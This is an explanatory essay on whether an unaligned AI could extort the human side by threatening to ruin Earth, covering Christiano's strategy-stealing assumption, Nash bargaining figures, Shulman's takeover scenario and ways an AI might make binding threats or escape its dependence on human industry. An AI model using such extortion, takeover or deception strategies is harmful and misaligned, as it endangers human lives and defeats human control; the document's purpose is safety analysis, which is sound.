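# Threats against Earth as bargaining leverage over human-aligned AI

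## The strategy-stealing argument and how a threat against Earth breaks it

AI alignment is the work of building AI systems that try to do what the people they serve want. Such systems are human-aligned, and systems that pursue goals humans do not share are unaligned. Researchers often ask what would happen if humans and the AI systems aligned with them (together, the human side) competed with powerful unaligned systems over the long-run future, when the human side's AI systems are also powerful.

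Unlike humans, an unaligned AI in such a competition may not need working ecosystems or a planet free of engineered plagues. It could therefore threaten to ruin Earth for humans unless it gets something it wants, such as money, computing hardware or a share of the resources in space.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this possibility in 2019. He was examining an argument that a large human majority has little to fear from a small unaligned minority, and he listed it as one of the ways the argument could fail.

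### Ninety-nine groups against one

Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Humans can expect to decide what happens to about 99% of the universe only if their resources grow at least as fast as the AI's. In *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, Mark Xu imagines two investment firms, one of which triples its money every year while the other doubles it. At those rates, if the faster-growing firm starts with 1% of the total money, it overtakes the other in the twelfth year and eventually owns nearly everything.

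Jessica Taylor replies to this worry with a result she proved in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her model, each player chooses an action, and a fixed rule then gives every player a share of the total. The shares are never negative and always add up to 1. The rule may also depend on some fact about the world that nobody knows in advance. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares, so no player has an advantage because of who they are.

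With 100 players, one of them the AI and the rest human groups of the same size, the argument runs like this:

1. The AI has some policy, meaning a probability for each action it might take.
2. Each of the 99 human groups adopts the same policy and draws its own action independently.
3. All 100 players now behave alike and the rule treats them alike, so each expects the same share, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.
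4. The shares add up to 1, so each player expects 1/100. The AI gets 1% and the humans get 99%.

The general theorem is that, for any whole number $k$ above 1, a coalition with at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players can secure at least $(k-1)/k$ of the expected shares. It does this by dividing into $k-1$ groups, each as large as the opposing coalition, and any players left over can do as they like. The guarantee is tight. A commenter pointed out that in some games a coalition with almost two thirds of the players cannot secure more than half the value.

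The result is attractive for two reasons. First, the human groups don't need large-scale coordination, since each has to hold together only as well as the AI's own coalition does. This helps because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Second, the theorem gives minorities no similar guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which everyone names a number and only those who named the most popular number get anything. A majority that picks its number at random and in secret can shut out almost everyone else, so a party with 1% of the players is guaranteed nothing in her model.

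Taylor also points out that the model differs greatly from the real world. The majority has to know something about a policy to copy it. Good actions also depend on an agent's circumstances, so the AI's plan for a mine it owns is of no use to a group that owns a port. She suggests treating an "action" as a method for turning an agent's circumstances into a plan for gaining resources, but leaves open how anyone would extract that method from another agent's behaviour.

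### The assumption underneath

To apply the theorem to real AI systems, Christiano assumed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of flexible influence. He called this the strategy-stealing assumption.

In game theory, a player "steals" a strategy by using one that the opponent could have used. Christiano imagined human-aligned systems searching for ways to gain influence as effectively as an unaligned AI and finding equally good ones, rather than watching the unaligned AI and copying its moves one step late.

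The word "flexible" matters more. Humans do not yet know what they want in the long run, so they need resources and power that they can decide how to use later. An unaligned AI that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips, the field's stock example, has no such uncertainty. If its best plan were good only for making paperclips, humans who copied the plan would end up with paperclips. The argument assumes that good long-run plans mostly involve gaining things that serve almost any goal, like money, hardware, knowledge and allies. A human-aligned AI can copy a plan for making money exactly and use the money for humans instead. Xu notes that if an AI spends its 10% of the world's power on paperclips, humanity loses that 10% and no more. The strategies to worry about are the ones that make power grow, and those look like the easiest to copy.

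People still rely on this argument. Raymond Douglas co-wrote a paper on how humans might gradually lose influence to AI systems, without any sudden takeover. His follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), lists the most prominent objections to that paper. The first is that humans could use strategy-stealing to keep pace, much as a small investor keeps pace with the market by buying an index fund. But while an index fund helps the investor keep up with people who pick better stocks, it offers little protection against someone who can burn down the stock exchange and wants to be paid not to.

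### Where the threat gets in

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thought the most important was a failure of alignment, where humans can build smart AI systems but cannot get them to serve human ends. Three others are relevant to threats against Earth.

One is human fragility. He wrote that an AI that cares only about paperclips could gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems people rely on. This is a problem partly because people want to stay alive, and partly because of a weakness specific to aligned AI. A system built to do what a certain person wants has a simple goal only while she is alive to be asked. If she dies before working out what she wants, her AI loses both the person it serves and its source of instructions. The paperclip AI doesn't have this weakness because its goal is already fully specified.

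Another way the strategy-stealing argument can fail is what Christiano called value-sensitive bargaining. Powerful agents may bargain over the whole universe instead of each taking a share and going their own way, and the result can then depend on what they value as well as what they own. In his example, 99% of agents hold values X and 1% hold values Y. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split, and the X-agents have no way to copy this threat.

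The X-agents cannot steal this strategy, even if both sides are equally hardy, because they have more to lose. The Y-agents were going to get 1%, so that is all they lose if the world ends. The X-agents could make the same threat, but they would be risking 99% to win the last 1%. Dividing into 99 groups does not help them, because the groups share the same values and each would count the others' losses as its own.

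The third failure is recklessness. An agent whose goals give it no reason to care whether the world survives can use risky methods that a careful agent must avoid. Christiano did not think this was a big deal, because he thought someone trying to kill everyone is much more likely to succeed than someone who is merely careless. That seems a fair answer about accidents. But he also counted it as reckless to commit to a later action when the commitment helps in bargaining but risks sacrificing part of the universe. A binding threat to ruin Earth is a deliberate commitment of this kind, so his argument about carelessness does not apply to it.

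The formal argument fails when the threat is added to its four steps. Suppose the AI's policy is to demand half of everything and ruin Earth if refused, and the 99 human groups adopt the same policy. Together, the hundred parties demand fifty times what exists. At most two can get what they demand, and the other 98 are committed to ruining Earth. The humans therefore die even though every party follows the same policy, as the argument requires.

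A threat to ruin Earth breaks steps 3 and 4 of the argument. Step 4 relied on shares that always add up to 1, so that humans got whatever the AI did not. Ruin shrinks the total, so a small share for the AI no longer means a large one for anyone else. Step 3 relied on a rule that treats all players alike, but a ruined Earth would take nearly everything from the human groups and perhaps very little from the AI. Humans can copy the AI's mines, laboratories and investments, and even its technical ability to wreck a biosphere, but the threat works because the AI does not need a biosphere, and humans cannot copy that.

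Xu reached a similar point by asking what "power" means. He observes that an AI's power might increase if all the humans were dead, while humanity's obviously would not, so the same act can advance one set of values and end the other. He tentatively suggests copying the patterns of thought that led the AI to its plan, rather than the whole plan. This would help keep the human side from being outwitted, since a side that thinks as well as its opponent should see the threat coming and could prepare for it. But the human side would still gain nothing by making the threat itself, so the difference in stakes would remain.

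### Extortion, war, accident and trade

An unaligned AI could harm Earth for several reasons, only some of which involve bargaining. Extortion means demanding a concession by threatening harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to cause. One test is whether the AI would still harm Earth if nobody could hear its demands. An extortionist would not, because harming Earth is useful to it only as a threat.

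An AI at war would carry out the destruction even if it gained no bargaining leverage, because it wants humans out of the way or wants the resources where they live. The AI in Xu's remark has a motive for war because its power rises once everyone is dead. War is also a problem for strategy-stealing, but for a different reason, because a successful first strike leaves nobody to copy it.

Accidental damage also passes the test of the unheard demand, because it would happen even if nobody heard a demand. An AI might poison rivers as a side effect of building factories. Humans might pay it to build cleaner ones, which would be an ordinary bargain. But if the AI deliberately chooses a dirtier process than it needs so that someone will pay it to stop, the extra pollution is extortion, even though building the factory is not.

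Both parties to a voluntary trade expect to end up better off than if they had never met. Extortion leaves its target worse off than if the threatener had never existed, even if the target gives in and Earth is unharmed.

These distinctions matter because a firm policy of never giving in could remove an extortionist's reason to make threats, but would do nothing about a war or a factory. An extortionist's threat also has to be credible, meaning that the target believes the AI would carry it out after a refusal. This is a weakness, because once the target has refused, ruining Earth gains the AI nothing and may leave it worse off. That is why commitments matter so much to the subject. The disagreement outcome is what each side is left with if bargaining fails and the threatener carries out the threat. It could be close to nothing for humans, while for the AI it depends on how much of what it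 values is on Earth.

### How far Christiano took the worry

Christiano raised this last point himself. He pointed out that an AI needs elaborate machinery to keep running, and that this could turn out to be a bigger or a smaller weakness than people's need for working ecosystems. If it is the bigger weakness, the human side holds the stronger threat.

He said he had no strong view of how severe bargaining failures would be, but could imagine them being a big deal. He did expect groups of agents with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes eventually, since otherwise there would be changes that all of them would prefer. A ruined Earth is an extremely inefficient outcome, so it should be rare if he is right. But he called this expectation "not obvious, especially in light of bargaining failures". Even if it holds, the human side could still lose a great deal, because handing over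 half the universe to save the planet is also an efficient outcome.

He concluded that the assumption is not really true but is a good enough approximation to act on. He wanted it mainly as a target for alignment research. If AI systems let humans gain flexible influence as fast as any unaligned competitor, then alignment research has met that target, and people can address the remaining failures one at a time, by technical means or by coordination (a majority can often stop a minority). This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it leaves the problem of threats for later, with no estimate of how large that problem is.

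Readers of the post were less confident in the verdict. In January 2021, *Credence polls for 26 claims from the 2019 Review* asked users of the forum LessWrong how likely it was that the assumption is good enough to act on. The 23 answers given by September 2025 ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%, and four were above 50%.

The poll shows little more than disagreement among a few people who chose to answer. Its creator called it an experiment and asked readers to treat the claims as less exact than proper forecasting questions. The wording is also ambiguous. It quotes Christiano's phrase about a good enough approximation but then restates the assumption as applying to "any strategy", so a reader who agreed with him that the assumption is false but useful could have answered high or low. The question also covers all eleven failures at once, so someone who answered 15% may have been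 thinking about misalignment or AI persuasion and may not have considered threats against ecosystems.

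## The view that the threat would win a large share

Christiano's example of the Y-agents rests on the best argument that an unaligned AI owning 1% of the world's resources could get half of them, despite its seemingly weak position. According to this argument, what each side would lose if talks failed matters more than what it owns.

Bargaining theory can express this argument in numbers. The amounts below are invented and aren't a forecast, but they help show which features of a threat matter. Whether the AI would survive its own attack has very little effect on the split, even though it seems important.

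### Nash's bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for predicting what two parties will agree on. It uses how much each party values each possible agreement, which economists call its utility, and how much each values the disagreement outcome. Let $h$ be the human side's utility if talks fail and $a$ the AI's. Nash's bargaining solution is the agreement that makes

$$(u_H - h)(u_A - a)$$

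as large as possible, where $u_H$ and $u_A$ are the two sides' utilities from the agreement. Each bracket is what one side gains by agreeing, so a deal that gives either side no gain scores zero.

Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, described two ways to derive a solution. One starts from general properties that a solution should have and deduces that only one agreement has all of them. For a bargain without threats, the main properties are these:

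- The parties leave nothing on the table.
- Parties in identical positions get identical results.
- The units in which anyone measures utility make no difference.
- Deleting an option that nobody would have chosen changes nothing.

The other way is to model the negotiation as a game in which each player acts alone, and to work out what the players would do.

Now suppose there are 100 units to divide and each side's utility is simply the number of units it gets. If the human side gets $x$, the AI gets $100 - x$, and the product is $(x - h)(100 - x - a)$. It peaks where its slope is zero, at

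$$x = \frac{100 + h - a}{2}.$$

In words, each side first takes what it would have had without a deal, and the two then split the remainder equally. If nobody makes a threat and each side keeps what it owns when talks fail, then $h$ is 99 and $a$ is 1. Nothing remains to split, so the result is 99 to 1.

### Choosing what happens if talks fail

This rule takes the disagreement outcome as given. In the published version of the paper, Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his treatment to situations in which threats can play a role. His negotiation has four steps:

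1. Each side chooses what it will do if talks fail, and tells the other.
2. Each side names the amount it demands.
3. If the two demands fit within what is available, both sides get what they demanded.
4. If they don't fit, both sides carry out their threats.

Steps 2 and 3 alone don't determine the outcome. If the AI is certain to demand 70, the human side can do no better than demand 30, and the same is true of any other pair of demands that adds up to 100. Nash dealt with this by supposing that the players are slightly unsure how much is available. As that uncertainty shrinks, the demands that make sense for both players approach the bargaining solution.

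In step 1, both sides choose their threats knowing how they will affect the split. In the 100-unit example, the human side's share depends only on the difference $h - a$, so the human side wants this difference to be as large as possible and the AI wants it to be as small as possible. The AI can therefore gain by threatening an action that would hurt it, if the action would hurt the human side more.

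The more familiar way to model failed talks assumes that each side would then do whatever served it best. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own action. An extortionist gains nothing by actually ruining Earth, so under this model Earth survives, the parties keep 99 and 1, and there is no leverage. If the sides instead choose their disagreement actions for their effect on the bargain, the extortionist picks ruin. In the simplest case below, the extortionist gets 49 more units under the second model than under the first.

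*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a paper on how agents in distant parts of the universe might cooperate without communicating, argues that the Nash equilibrium may be the wrong disagreement point. It describes Nash's alternative, the "threat game" disagreement point, which always exists and is unique in his two-player game. In one of the paper's examples, the threats would leave the first player with −3 and the second with 2. Both players stick to these threats because neither could get a better bargain by switching to another.

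Step 4 of Nash's threat game rests on the large assumption that threats bind both sides. If their demands clash, both sides carry out their threats, even if by then they would much rather not. Calculations from the model can therefore show how much a binding threat would be worth, but not whether an AI could bind itself or would carry out the threat.

### Four threats and what they win

The table shows the split without any threat and under four versions of a threat against Earth. The human side's utility equals its share in every row except the last, where it is the square root of its share.

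| If talks fail | Human side has | AI has | Agreed split (human side / AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side keeps what it owns | 99 | 1 | 99 / 1 |
| Both sides lose everything | 0 | 0 | 50 / 50 |
| Only the human side loses everything | 0 | 1 | 49.5 / 50.5 |
| The human side keeps most of its share | 90 | 0.5 | 94.75 / 5.25 |
| Only the human side loses everything, and its utility is the square root of its share | 0 | 1 | 33 / 67 |

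If both sides would lose everything without a deal, neither has anything to fall back on, so they split the 100 units evenly. Christiano's Y-agents demand the same even split in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The AI's holdings rise from 1 unit to 50, even though carrying out the threat would destroy it too.

The same threat is worth less to a richer AI. An AI that owned 40 units would gain only 10 by threatening to ruin both sides. If it owned 60, an even split would cost it 10, and the human side would have a reason to make the threat instead. A threat of mutual ruin moves both sides toward an even split, so it favours whichever side started with less.

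If the AI keeps its 1 unit even without a deal, its fallback is slightly better, and the other 99 units depend on a deal. The AI gets half of those, 49.5, plus its own 1, for a total of 50.5.

The third threat is much milder for humans, perhaps because they have hardened their food supply and medical defences or have settled elsewhere. If talks fail, the human side keeps 90 units and the AI keeps half a unit, so 9.5 units depend on a deal. Each side gets 4.75 of these on top of what it would have kept, which leaves the human side with 94.75. That is 4.25 units less than it would have in a world without threats, while the AI's share is about five times larger. A partial threat can therefore benefit a small AI greatly without being a catastrophe for the human side. Most of the improvement over the first two threats comes from the 90 units the human side keeps if talks fail, which is the main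 reason to invest in protecting Earth.

### When survival matters more than the size of the share

In the square-root case, the human side's utility is the square root of the units it gets, so each additional unit is worth less to it than the one before. It values a move from 0 to 25 units as much as a move from 25 to 100, since the square root rises by 5 each time. The AI still values every unit equally, as an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might.

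The rule now gives the human side the $x$ that maximises $\sqrt{x}\,(99 - x)$. The slope is zero when $99 - x = 2x$, which gives 33 for the human side and 67 for the AI. The human side does worse than before because it is more afraid of ending up with nothing. It would take 30 units for certain over a coin toss for all 100 or none, while the AI would take the coin toss. In a negotiation where holding out for more risks a breakdown, the side that minds the risk less gets more.

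This pattern holds for other curves. If the human side's utility is its share raised to some power $p$ between 0 and 1, its share under the same threat is $99p/(1+p)$. This gives the 49.5 in the table at $p = 1$ and the 33 at $p = 1/2$. At $p = 1/10$, where the human side cares a lot about having something and hardly at all about how much, it gets 9 units.

By the human side's own standards, the loss is smaller than these shares suggest. With $p$ equal to one tenth, the human side falls from 99 units to 9 but keeps nearly four-fifths of the utility it would have had without a threat. It keeps about 58% in the square-root case and 50% when utility equals the share. People who would be content with a safe planet and a modest piece of the universe are easy to extort for the rest, but they also mind losing it least. How reassuring this is depends on whether present people's contentment is the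 right measure. Someone who thinks the distant future could hold an enormous number of good lives, each counting equally, would say that 90 units had been lost and would want $p$ close to 1.

Real people's utility probably rises steeply at first and then levels off. Nearly everyone cares intensely about staying alive, but few care about the difference between 60% and 70% of the galaxies. So the even split is probably too generous to the human side if ordinary people do the bargaining and everything they have is at stake.

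### Why threatening back helps so little

The human side would gain almost nothing here by answering a threat with one of its own, such as destroying all the AI's hardware if the AI attacks. This is true even though mutual threats of this kind have been central to relations between nuclear powers.

The first two threats in the table differ only in whether the AI's last unit survives. If the human side has no counter-threat, carrying out the threat would leave it with nothing and the AI with 1, so the split is 49.5 to 50.5. If the human side can make the AI lose everything too, the split is 50 to 50. The counter-threat therefore gains the human side half a unit, however many resources it takes to build. It cannot gain more, because it can only lower $a$ from 1 to 0.

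Writing out the choices in the threat game gives the same calculation. The AI can ruin Earth or leave it alone, and the human side can wreck the AI's hardware or leave it alone. Whatever the other side does, ruining Earth lowers $h$ by 99 and wrecking the hardware lowers $a$ by 1. Both sides threaten destruction because doing so shifts $h - a$ in their favour, but the AI's threat shifts it 99 times as far as the human side's.

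For a counter-threat to restore the original 99 units, with $h$ still at 0, $a$ would have to be −98. The human side would have to threaten an outcome that the AI considered far worse than getting nothing. It could do this to an AI that strongly wants some event never to happen, although threatening to cause that event would make the human side an extortionist too. It couldn't do this to an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips, because that number can't fall below zero.

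Christiano's point that an AI may depend on fragile infrastructure is therefore less reassuring than it sounds when the AI is small. The human side gains half a unit if it can wreck that infrastructure only after the AI has struck. It would gain far more if it could exploit this weakness to prevent the strike, because that would raise $h$.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes puts the asymmetry more strongly, saying that unaligned AIs can use wars, pandemics and food shortages to harm people who have aligned AI, and that the reverse is much less true. Largely for this reason, and because humans are bad at coordinating, he considers the strategy-stealing assumption more or less completely false and not worth much thought. He doesn't work this remark out into an argument, and Christiano's worry about infrastructure is a fair reason to doubt that only one side is fragile. But the case for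 a large share doesn't depend on the harm being one-sided. In the table, an AI that would die along with everyone else still gets 50 units, compared with 50.5 for one that would be unharmed.

One-sided harm matters much more if the AI can threaten again. Suppose the first threat succeeds and the AI now owns 50.5 units. If it can make a second threat that, if carried out, would leave the human side with nothing and the AI with everything it already owns, then $h$ is 0 and $a$ is 50.5, and the human side gets 24.75. Each further threat of this kind halves the human side's share again, so a third leaves it with about 12.4.

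If each threat would instead ruin both sides completely, the first one brings the split to 50 to 50. Later threats change nothing, because the AI then has as much to lose as the human side. So a counter-threat that was worth half a unit at the start is worth about 25 units by the second round. This reasoning goes beyond Nash's model, in which the parties make a single agreement and keep it, but it suggests that the ability to hurt an AI becomes useful at about the time the AI acquires something worth protecting.

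### Shulman's rogue AI at the bargaining table

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the long-run effects of advanced AI, gave a more concrete account in a podcast interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023). He described how AI systems that had escaped human control might use their intelligence to gain power over the physical world. One possibility he raised was a biological threat capable of killing most people.

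Shulman's main point was about deterrence. Governments that discovered their AI systems were misbehaving would want to destroy the data centres, but they would hesitate if the AI had demonstrated a threat against Earth, because it would then be dealing with them as a superpower. He said they would treat it like a country with enough nuclear weapons to destroy them, rather than like a lone criminal.

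Patel asked whether governments wouldn't rather lose most of their people than surrender all power to an AI. Shulman answered that they would be choosing between certain death now and promises that might not be true. The AI could promise to treat humanity well if people let it build machines that could run without human help. Nobody would have a good way to check the promise, but many would take that risk rather than face certain death.

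Shulman called the threat a "starting bargaining position", which by itself would not be enough for a takeover but could hold off many countermeasures and win a lot of influence. The AI could combine it with offers of valuable technology, particularly to countries that were behind in AI and distrusted those ahead. It could also threaten individual leaders, or treat those who gave in better than those who resisted. He compared this with the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, where a small force with some technological advantages gathered local allies who did most of the fighting, and then gradually subjugated those allies too.

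He also argued that the AI might be hard to deter. Training constantly creates and deletes copies of AI systems, so goals that survive training are unlikely to put much weight on the survival of any one copy. A group of such systems could accept enormous destruction if some copies survived with enough equipment to rebuild an industrial economy. In the table, $a$ would then stay near its original value even after a war that killed everyone.

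Shulman was clear that the main limit on this is the AI's dependence on the human economy. Making advanced chips with current technology requires huge supply chains, so destroying human society would also destroy the AI's prospects until it had far more compact and flexible means of production. Large data centres are also easy to identify and attack, and he thought an AI would be most vulnerable early on. Some AIs might also be easier to deter because they compete with each other. If there were several AI factions, two that fought a ruinous war would both fall behind the ones that stayed out of it.

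The AI's dependence on human industry changes the split by half a unit in Nash's model. It matters a great deal in Shulman's account, because it affects whether the AI would dare to attack and how confidently governments could call its bluff. Nash's model leaves out these effects because it treats threats as binding.

Shulman's scenario is also harsher than the one Christiano was considering. In the branch he described, all the world's AI systems have already been working against their owners, so humans have no aligned AI to help them detect a threat or defend against it. The AI also wants control, and it first asks for time and freedom from interference. Shulman's account supports the claim that a threat of mass death would get governments to negotiate and keep them from attacking, but he didn't estimate what share the AI would end up with.

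### How much weight the even split can bear

The figure of 50 units comes from Nash's property that parties in identical positions get identical results. The AI and the human side each count as one party, so when both stand to lose everything, they split the total equally. But the human side may not be one party. Suppose all 99 human groups bargain separately, and everyone loses everything unless all hundred parties agree. The natural extension of Nash's rule picks the split that maximizes the product of all hundred gains, which gives each party 1 unit. That is what the AI already owned, so it gains nothing from the threat.

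If the gains were divided equally among negotiators, an AI facing 99 humans could send 99 copies of itself and bring the split back to even. The number of negotiators is a poor measure of bargaining power when one side can add as many as it likes. But an equal split between the two sides is only a convention for cases where we know nothing else about them. In models where two sides take turns making offers, the more patient side gets more. An AI that expects humans to find and shut down its hardware might be in a great hurry, which would push its share well below half. A government whose citizens were terrified might be in an even greater hurry, which would favor the AI.

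A small game from later online discussion of strategy-stealing supports a similar conclusion without binding threats. Players A and B compete for a prize that only one can win. Each values winning at 3 and total loss, in which nobody wins, at 0. If the other player wins, A still gets 2 but B gets 0.

A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same choices, except that B's button gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

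On B's turn, pressing is worth $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ to B and passing is worth 1.5, so B will press. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A, but surrendering gives A a certain 2, so A surrenders at once. Nobody takes any risk and the outcome is efficient, but B wins outright because A would rather lose to B than risk everything.

B doesn't need to commit to anything, because B would want to press the button anyway. The game is therefore a good model of a reckless competitor but a worse one of extortion. An AI whose best route to power happened to endanger Earth would have this kind of leverage over a cautious human side without making a threat.

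Some defenders of strategy-stealing answer that such cases are exceptions. They argue that most resources that matter for the long-run future are in space, and very little that happens on Earth could destroy them. So once the alignment problem is solved, agents who care mainly about the long run are dividing a nearly fixed total, and Taylor's argument about coalitions roughly applies again. They allow some exceptions to this, such as a physical catastrophe that even a very small agent could set off and that could spread through space.

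In Nash's terms, this reply is that $h$ stays high. If human-aligned AI systems would still claim their share of the stars after Earth was ruined, and would use it in ways the dead would have approved of, a human side that cared only about the long run might keep something like the 90 units in the table. It would then give up about 4 units to avoid the threat. The reply depends on those systems knowing what to do without anyone to ask, which Christiano doubted when he described human fragility.

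The outcome also depends on who does the bargaining. The negotiators would be living on the threatened planet, and most of them would not regard a galaxy full of well-intentioned machines as 90% of what they had to lose. Whether the model predicts that the AI gets 5 units or 67 depends mostly on what the human side thinks it would still have if Earth were gone. How much the AI owns and whether it would survive hardly affect the result.

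## The view that the threat would not be believed

In Nash's model, both sides carry out their threats whenever their demands clash, and the even split depends on this. A real AI could change its mind after a refusal. If the human side expected that, it would have no reason to give in.

There are three main reasons to doubt an AI's threat against Earth. The AI gains nothing by ruining Earth once humans have refused its demands. It may depend on the people and industry it is threatening. And making Earth uninhabitable is very hard, so the AI may be bluffing about what it can do.

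### What the AI gains after a refusal

Suppose again that the AI owns 1 unit out of 100 and demands an even split. If the human side refuses, ruining Earth would gain the AI nothing and leave it with nothing to bargain with. The human side can work this out beforehand and refuse.

This is a good argument, but the human side has to be very sure of it. Let $b$ be the probability it gives to the AI carrying out the threat after a refusal, and let $h$ be what it would have left if that happened. Refusing is then worth $99(1-b) + bh$ on average, while paying $d$ units leaves it with $99 - d$. If its utility is simply its share, it does better by paying whenever

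$$d < b(99 - h).$$

If ruin would leave the threatened side with nothing and it thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI would carry out its threat, it should give up as much as 9.9 units. At 1%, it should give up almost one unit, which would nearly double what the AI owns. A side that is more afraid of ending up with nothing should give up more. With the square-root utility from the earlier table, it should give up as much as 18.8 units to avoid a 10% chance of ruin.

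These figures assume that paying ends the danger. Suppose the human side thinks there is a 5% chance that the AI will ruin Earth even after being paid. If refusing carries a 10% chance of ruin, the most the human side should pay then falls from 9.9 units to about 5.2. If ruin is as likely after payment as after refusal, the human side gains nothing by paying. So the AI has to convince people both that it will go ahead if they refuse and that it will stop if they pay. If people have caught the AI deceiving them, it may find it harder to make them believe the promise than the threat.

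### Schelling and Kahn on making threats credible

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, asked in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) how anyone could believe a threat that would also hurt the threatener if carried out.

One of his answers was that the threatener can give up its ability to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who sees the fire knows this. The tactic works only if the other side finds out in time and hasn't already made a commitment of its own. The human side, for example, could commit first to refusing.

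Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme version of the idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a doomsday machine, a device that could kill everyone on Earth, connected to a computer that would trigger it automatically if an enemy crossed a stated line. No leader would have to give the order, so a leader's loss of nerve could not stop it. Kahn described the machine to criticise a way of thinking about deterrence. The machine would be frightening and nearly certain to work, but nobody could control it, and a single error might kill everyone. He found that almost everyone rejected it.

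The Soviet Union took a step toward a doomsday machine when it developed Perimeter, often known as "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated its leaders (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025). But people's best reason for not building a doomsday machine is that they live on the planet it would destroy. An unaligned AI that could do without a biosphere would lack that reason.

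Schelling's second answer is what he called a threat that leaves something to chance. The threatener can start a process that might get out of hand, as a crisis between nuclear powers might, and let the danger grow until one side gives in. This doesn't require anyone to choose ruin.

In the 100-unit example, the human side would probably give in first. Suppose the AI demands an even split and the standoff could ruin both sides. The human side gets 50 units for certain if it gives in, and keeps 99 if it holds out and nothing goes wrong, so it should hold out only while the chance of ruin is below 49.5%. The AI keeps 1 unit if it backs down and gets 50 if it wins, so it should hold out until the chance of ruin reaches 98%. Starting with so little helps the AI, as it did in Nash's model, but here neither side needs a binding threat. This advantage mostly disappears if the AI starts with more.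 With 40 units, the AI should back down when the chance of ruin reaches 20%, and the human side at about 17%.

His third answer was reputation. A threatener that has always carried out its threats has a reason to carry out the next one, because it would lose future concessions by backing down. This works badly for the destruction of Earth, which can happen only once and would leave few people for the reputation to influence. Hammond and colleagues also point out that to build such a reputation, the threatener has to carry out threats at a loss to itself and then escape punishment.

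But Schelling noticed that a threatener can break a large threat into small ones and carry out the first few to show that it will carry out the rest. An AI could do limited damage to one region and then ask for a little more each time. Copies of an AI might also share a reputation, so if one carried out a threat, people would have good reason to expect the same of every other copy in a similar position.

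### Why software might bind itself more easily

Hammond and colleagues say that an actor makes a commitment when it binds itself so that going back on its word is impossible or would leave it much worse off. Software can sometimes make commitments that people can't. For example, an AI system could be bound to erase a secret it has learned, while a human official could only promise not to repeat it.

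In theory, an AI could use the same ability to make a threat:

1. Before making its demand, the AI fixes the code that will decide what it does after a refusal.
2. It lets the human side's AI systems read this code, or run copies of it in simulated negotiations where the human side refuses.
3. If the copies carry out the threat every time, the human side has strong evidence that the original would too.

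Hammond and colleagues say that mutual transparency of this kind has yet to find practical applications. One obstacle is that today's most capable AI systems are neural networks with enormous numbers of learned values, and nobody can tell from those values what a system would do in a crisis. A copy might behave differently if it could tell that it was in a simulation. The human side would also need to know that the code it had inspected was the code controlling the weapon, and that the AI couldn't replace it later.

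An AI could avoid some of these difficulties by handing the decision to a much simpler program with one trigger and one response. The human side could check such a program without understanding the AI that wrote it. To believe the threat, the human side would still need proof that the program was connected to a working weapon, but the more the AI revealed about the weapon, the easier the weapon would be to disable.

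People will want AI systems that can make trustworthy promises, because such systems could trade and sign agreements with less fear of betrayal. But the methods that make promises trustworthy would also make threats more credible, which is why Hammond and colleagues call the ability to commit "dual-use". They give the example of ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. Ransomware works better if the attacker can make a binding promise to restore the data. Extortion against Earth would likewise work better if the attacker could make a binding promise to leave Earth alone once its demands were met.

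One proposal is to limit the kinds of commitments that AI agents may make and keep humans involved in high-stakes decisions. An unaligned AI outside human control would ignore a rule against binding threats, but it might depend on tools for proving what code is running. People could decide where to install those tools and what the tools can verify.

Arrangements that nobody can stop also go wrong. During the Iraq war in 2003, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. An AI that built an irrevocable threat would risk losing everything it had on Earth to a similar failure. That risk should discourage an AI with a lot to lose, but would only weakly deter one that owns 1 unit and hopes for 50.

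### An AI that needs the power grid

An AI has a much stronger reason not to bind itself to ruining Earth if it would die too. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself.

Its argument starts with the electricity that AI systems need, which comes from grids that people operate. Many parts of those grids break, and other people have to make and replace those parts. The processors that run AI systems last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires the huge supply chain that Shulman described, where each stage depends on a few companies in different countries. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers, who learned it from experience and from each other. Other organisations have struggled to copy it, even with people to do the work.

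AI Impacts argues that even an AI intelligent enough to learn to do all of this couldn't be confident that it could without trying, so killing everyone first would mean staking its future on untested skills. Practising first would be safer but easier to notice, because people should be able to tell whether an AI is running a chip factory, even if they may struggle to tell whether it is lying about its goals. The AI could persuade or force experts to help, but it would need a great many of them across the world.

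The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so cares about surviving. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without such goals might destroy itself along with everyone else, much as some human murderers kill themselves along with their victims. It considers this a real problem, but a different one from the usual scenario in which an AI kills people to gain power.

One reader complained that the post never tries to solve the AI's problems from the AI's point of view, and so misses obvious partial solutions. The criticism is fair when applied to extortion. An AI could threaten harm that would spare the chip factories and their workers. It could stockpile processors before making its demand. It might not need to practise in secret, because companies are already trying to automate factories and an AI could wait for them to finish.

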